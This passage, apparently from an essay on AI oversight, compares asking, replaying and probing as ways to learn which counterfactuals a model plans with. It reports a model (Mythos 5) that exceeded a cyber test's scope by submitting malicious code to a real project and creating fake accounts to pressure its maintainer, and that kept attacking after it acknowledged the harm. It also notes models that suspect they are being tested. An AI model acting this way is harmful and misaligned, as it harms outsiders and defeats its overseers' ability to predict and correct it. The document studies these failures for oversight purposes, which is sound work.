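An overseer can start by asking an AI about the counterfactuals it plans with. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid, all of which it could see at every step. They also showed it the same grids separately and asked what each move would do, for example whether it would hit a wall if it went left.

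In 33 situations that Okcu and colleagues chose for studying failures, the model answered 94% of the questions about neighbouring walls correctly, or 97% when they took its most common answer out of ten. They also examined three decisions in which the model had walked into a wall, although in all three it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

Three cases picked because they were failures don't show how common the problem is. Okcu and colleagues also point out that a separate question may bring out information that the model never used when it chose its move. A larger test had a similar result, though. The model mostly changed its mind about what to do without changing its account of where it was. They tracked its preferred move as it reasoned and asked it six questions about its current state along the way. Its preference changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers changed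 between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

Replaying a situation with one fact changed tests the AI's decision directly. The most serious example so far followed a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

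Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas". If its plan depended on that belief, correcting the belief should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of its task.

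After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run that Järviniemi and colleagues observed, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the six other models compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would hurt somebody, although for some of them the result depended on how the researchers worded the question.

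An overseer who relied on Mythos 5's answers would therefore have predicted its behaviour badly. The replays don't show which counterfactuals it planned with, because a choice depends on values as well as forecasts. Perhaps it planned as though the maintainer were simulated, whatever it said when asked. Or perhaps it expected to harm someone but gave this little weight while working on the task.

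Other evidence from the same investigation suggests that Mythos 5 gave too little weight to harm. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios with similar temptations, and the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. When it held back, the reasons it wrote down were mainly practical, such as being unable to set up an email account. Its plans therefore seem to have depended much more on whether an attack would work than on whether it would hurt anybody.

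Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found in the model's reasoning about the maintainer supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the model's goal partly shaped its forecasts, so an overseer can't assess the two separately.

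Replays have their own weakness, since a model may notice them. In 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replays for a similar reason. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. As with the weather reporter in training, a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look the same in a replay as one that always behaves well.

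Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out the third method, reading internal states. Okcu and colleagues trained probes, small programs that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, a probe could place it within one cell of its true position 96% of the time. After it had reasoned, this fell to 61%, even though its moves then fitted its apparent beliefs and preferences better. Okcu and colleagues measured the misfit by how much value a move gives up compared with the best move, judged by the beliefs they decoded and the preferences they inferred from the model's choices. On average, this loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

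In a comparison on 15 grids, asking the model also worked better than probing it. Its answers about neighbouring walls were all correct, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether the model had reasoned yet. This comparison may overstate the advantage of asking, because the model had no reason to misreport a wall that everybody could see. The theorem is about questions that evaluators can't check, for which a mediocre probe could still be more useful than a fluent answer.

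A probe can also find information that the model doesn't act on. In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, a probe trained on the model's internal activity predicted the best move 96% of the time, but the model's actual move only 45%. This may be partly because the best moves follow one consistent rule, which makes them easier to learn. Still, an overseer who found a good map of the grid inside this model would be wrong to conclude that the model was following it.

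To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something and see whether the choice changes. Okcu and colleagues did this in two ways, and the results were very different:

- They added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice in about 10% of cases.
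- They edited its internal activity over the last dozen or so word fragments of its reasoning. Pushing the activity towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activity altogether with that from another decision worked in 21% of cases at best.

Internal edits can work, as G. and Lindsey's edits to Llama did. The failures Okcu and colleagues report apply only to the places and kinds of edit they tried. But at present, an overseer who wants to know whether a model's plan depends on a particular fact will often learn more by changing that fact in the text than by editing the model's internals.

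The written reasoning is less informative than it looks. Okcu and colleagues found that the grid model's preferred move typically settled about 500 word fragments before the model stated its decision in writing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide, as models solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down and get better at controlling what their written reasoning shows.

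The methods are more useful together. An overseer could ask a model what each option would do and let it choose, then change one relevant fact and repeat both steps. If the forecast and the choice both change as they should, the model is probably planning with something like the forecast it reports. If only the forecast changes, as with Mythos 5, the overseer can try changing a fact that matters to the task, such as whether the maintainer ever accepts code from strangers. If the plan responds to this fact but not to the harm, that would suggest the model's values are at fault, whereas a plan that responds to neither would suggest that it isn't using its model of the maintainer at all.

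### Checking forecasts and agreeing on the question

If counterfactuals are facts about the world, an overseer mainly needs to compare the AI's model with the world. The AI could forecast the outcome of every option, and the overseer could occasionally carry out an option the AI had rejected, choosing the occasions at random. Over time, this would show how accurate its forecasts for rejected options were. An evaluation simulator would have nothing to gain in these cases, provided the overseer could see the true outcome and scored the forecasts against it. Some options are too dangerous to try, and for those the overseer would have to rely on the AI's record in safer cases.

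If counterfactuals are partly chosen, this test is still necessary, but the overseer and the AI must first agree on what they are forecasting. Suppose an AI always picks one box in the 90% version of Newcomb's problem. Conditioning on the choice, it forecasts $101,000 for taking both. The overseer then makes it take both boxes on random occasions that the predictor can't foresee, and it gets $901,000 on average, because the opaque box is full about 90% of the time. The figures differ because, as in the earlier experiments on Newcomb's problem, watching agents choose measures something different from assigning their choices by surprise. The overseer's choice of test therefore determines which counterfactual counts as correct, and so whether the AI's forecast looks badly wrong.

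More ordinary questions have the same gap. In Richens, Beard and Thompson's medical example, an AI that took the second treatment as the default could honestly say that giving it harms nobody. An overseer who hadn't specified the default might approve the plan on hearing this, and checking the AI's model of the disease would reveal no error.

Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the AI and its developers share a list of variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Without this assumption, they say, it may be hard even to define an honest answer. A realist about causation can accept that such an agreement is needed, since two people can't compare answers until they know they are answering the same question. But for the realist, the agreement only identifies which fact the overseer wants. On the other view, it is also part of what makes the answer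 correct, so people have to keep control of it. Otherwise an AI could pass every factual test while measuring its effects against a baseline that nobody had approved.

The AISI replays involved both kinds of information. Whether the maintainer was a real person was a fact, which Mythos 5 could report correctly once it had enough evidence. The testers had to specify whether the task permitted attacks on outsiders. Sixteen factual additions stopped none of the observed attacks, whereas adding an explicit instruction stopped most of them. In the three runs where the attack went ahead despite the instruction, the model had been given both the facts and the rule, so the overseer would still have had to watch what it did.
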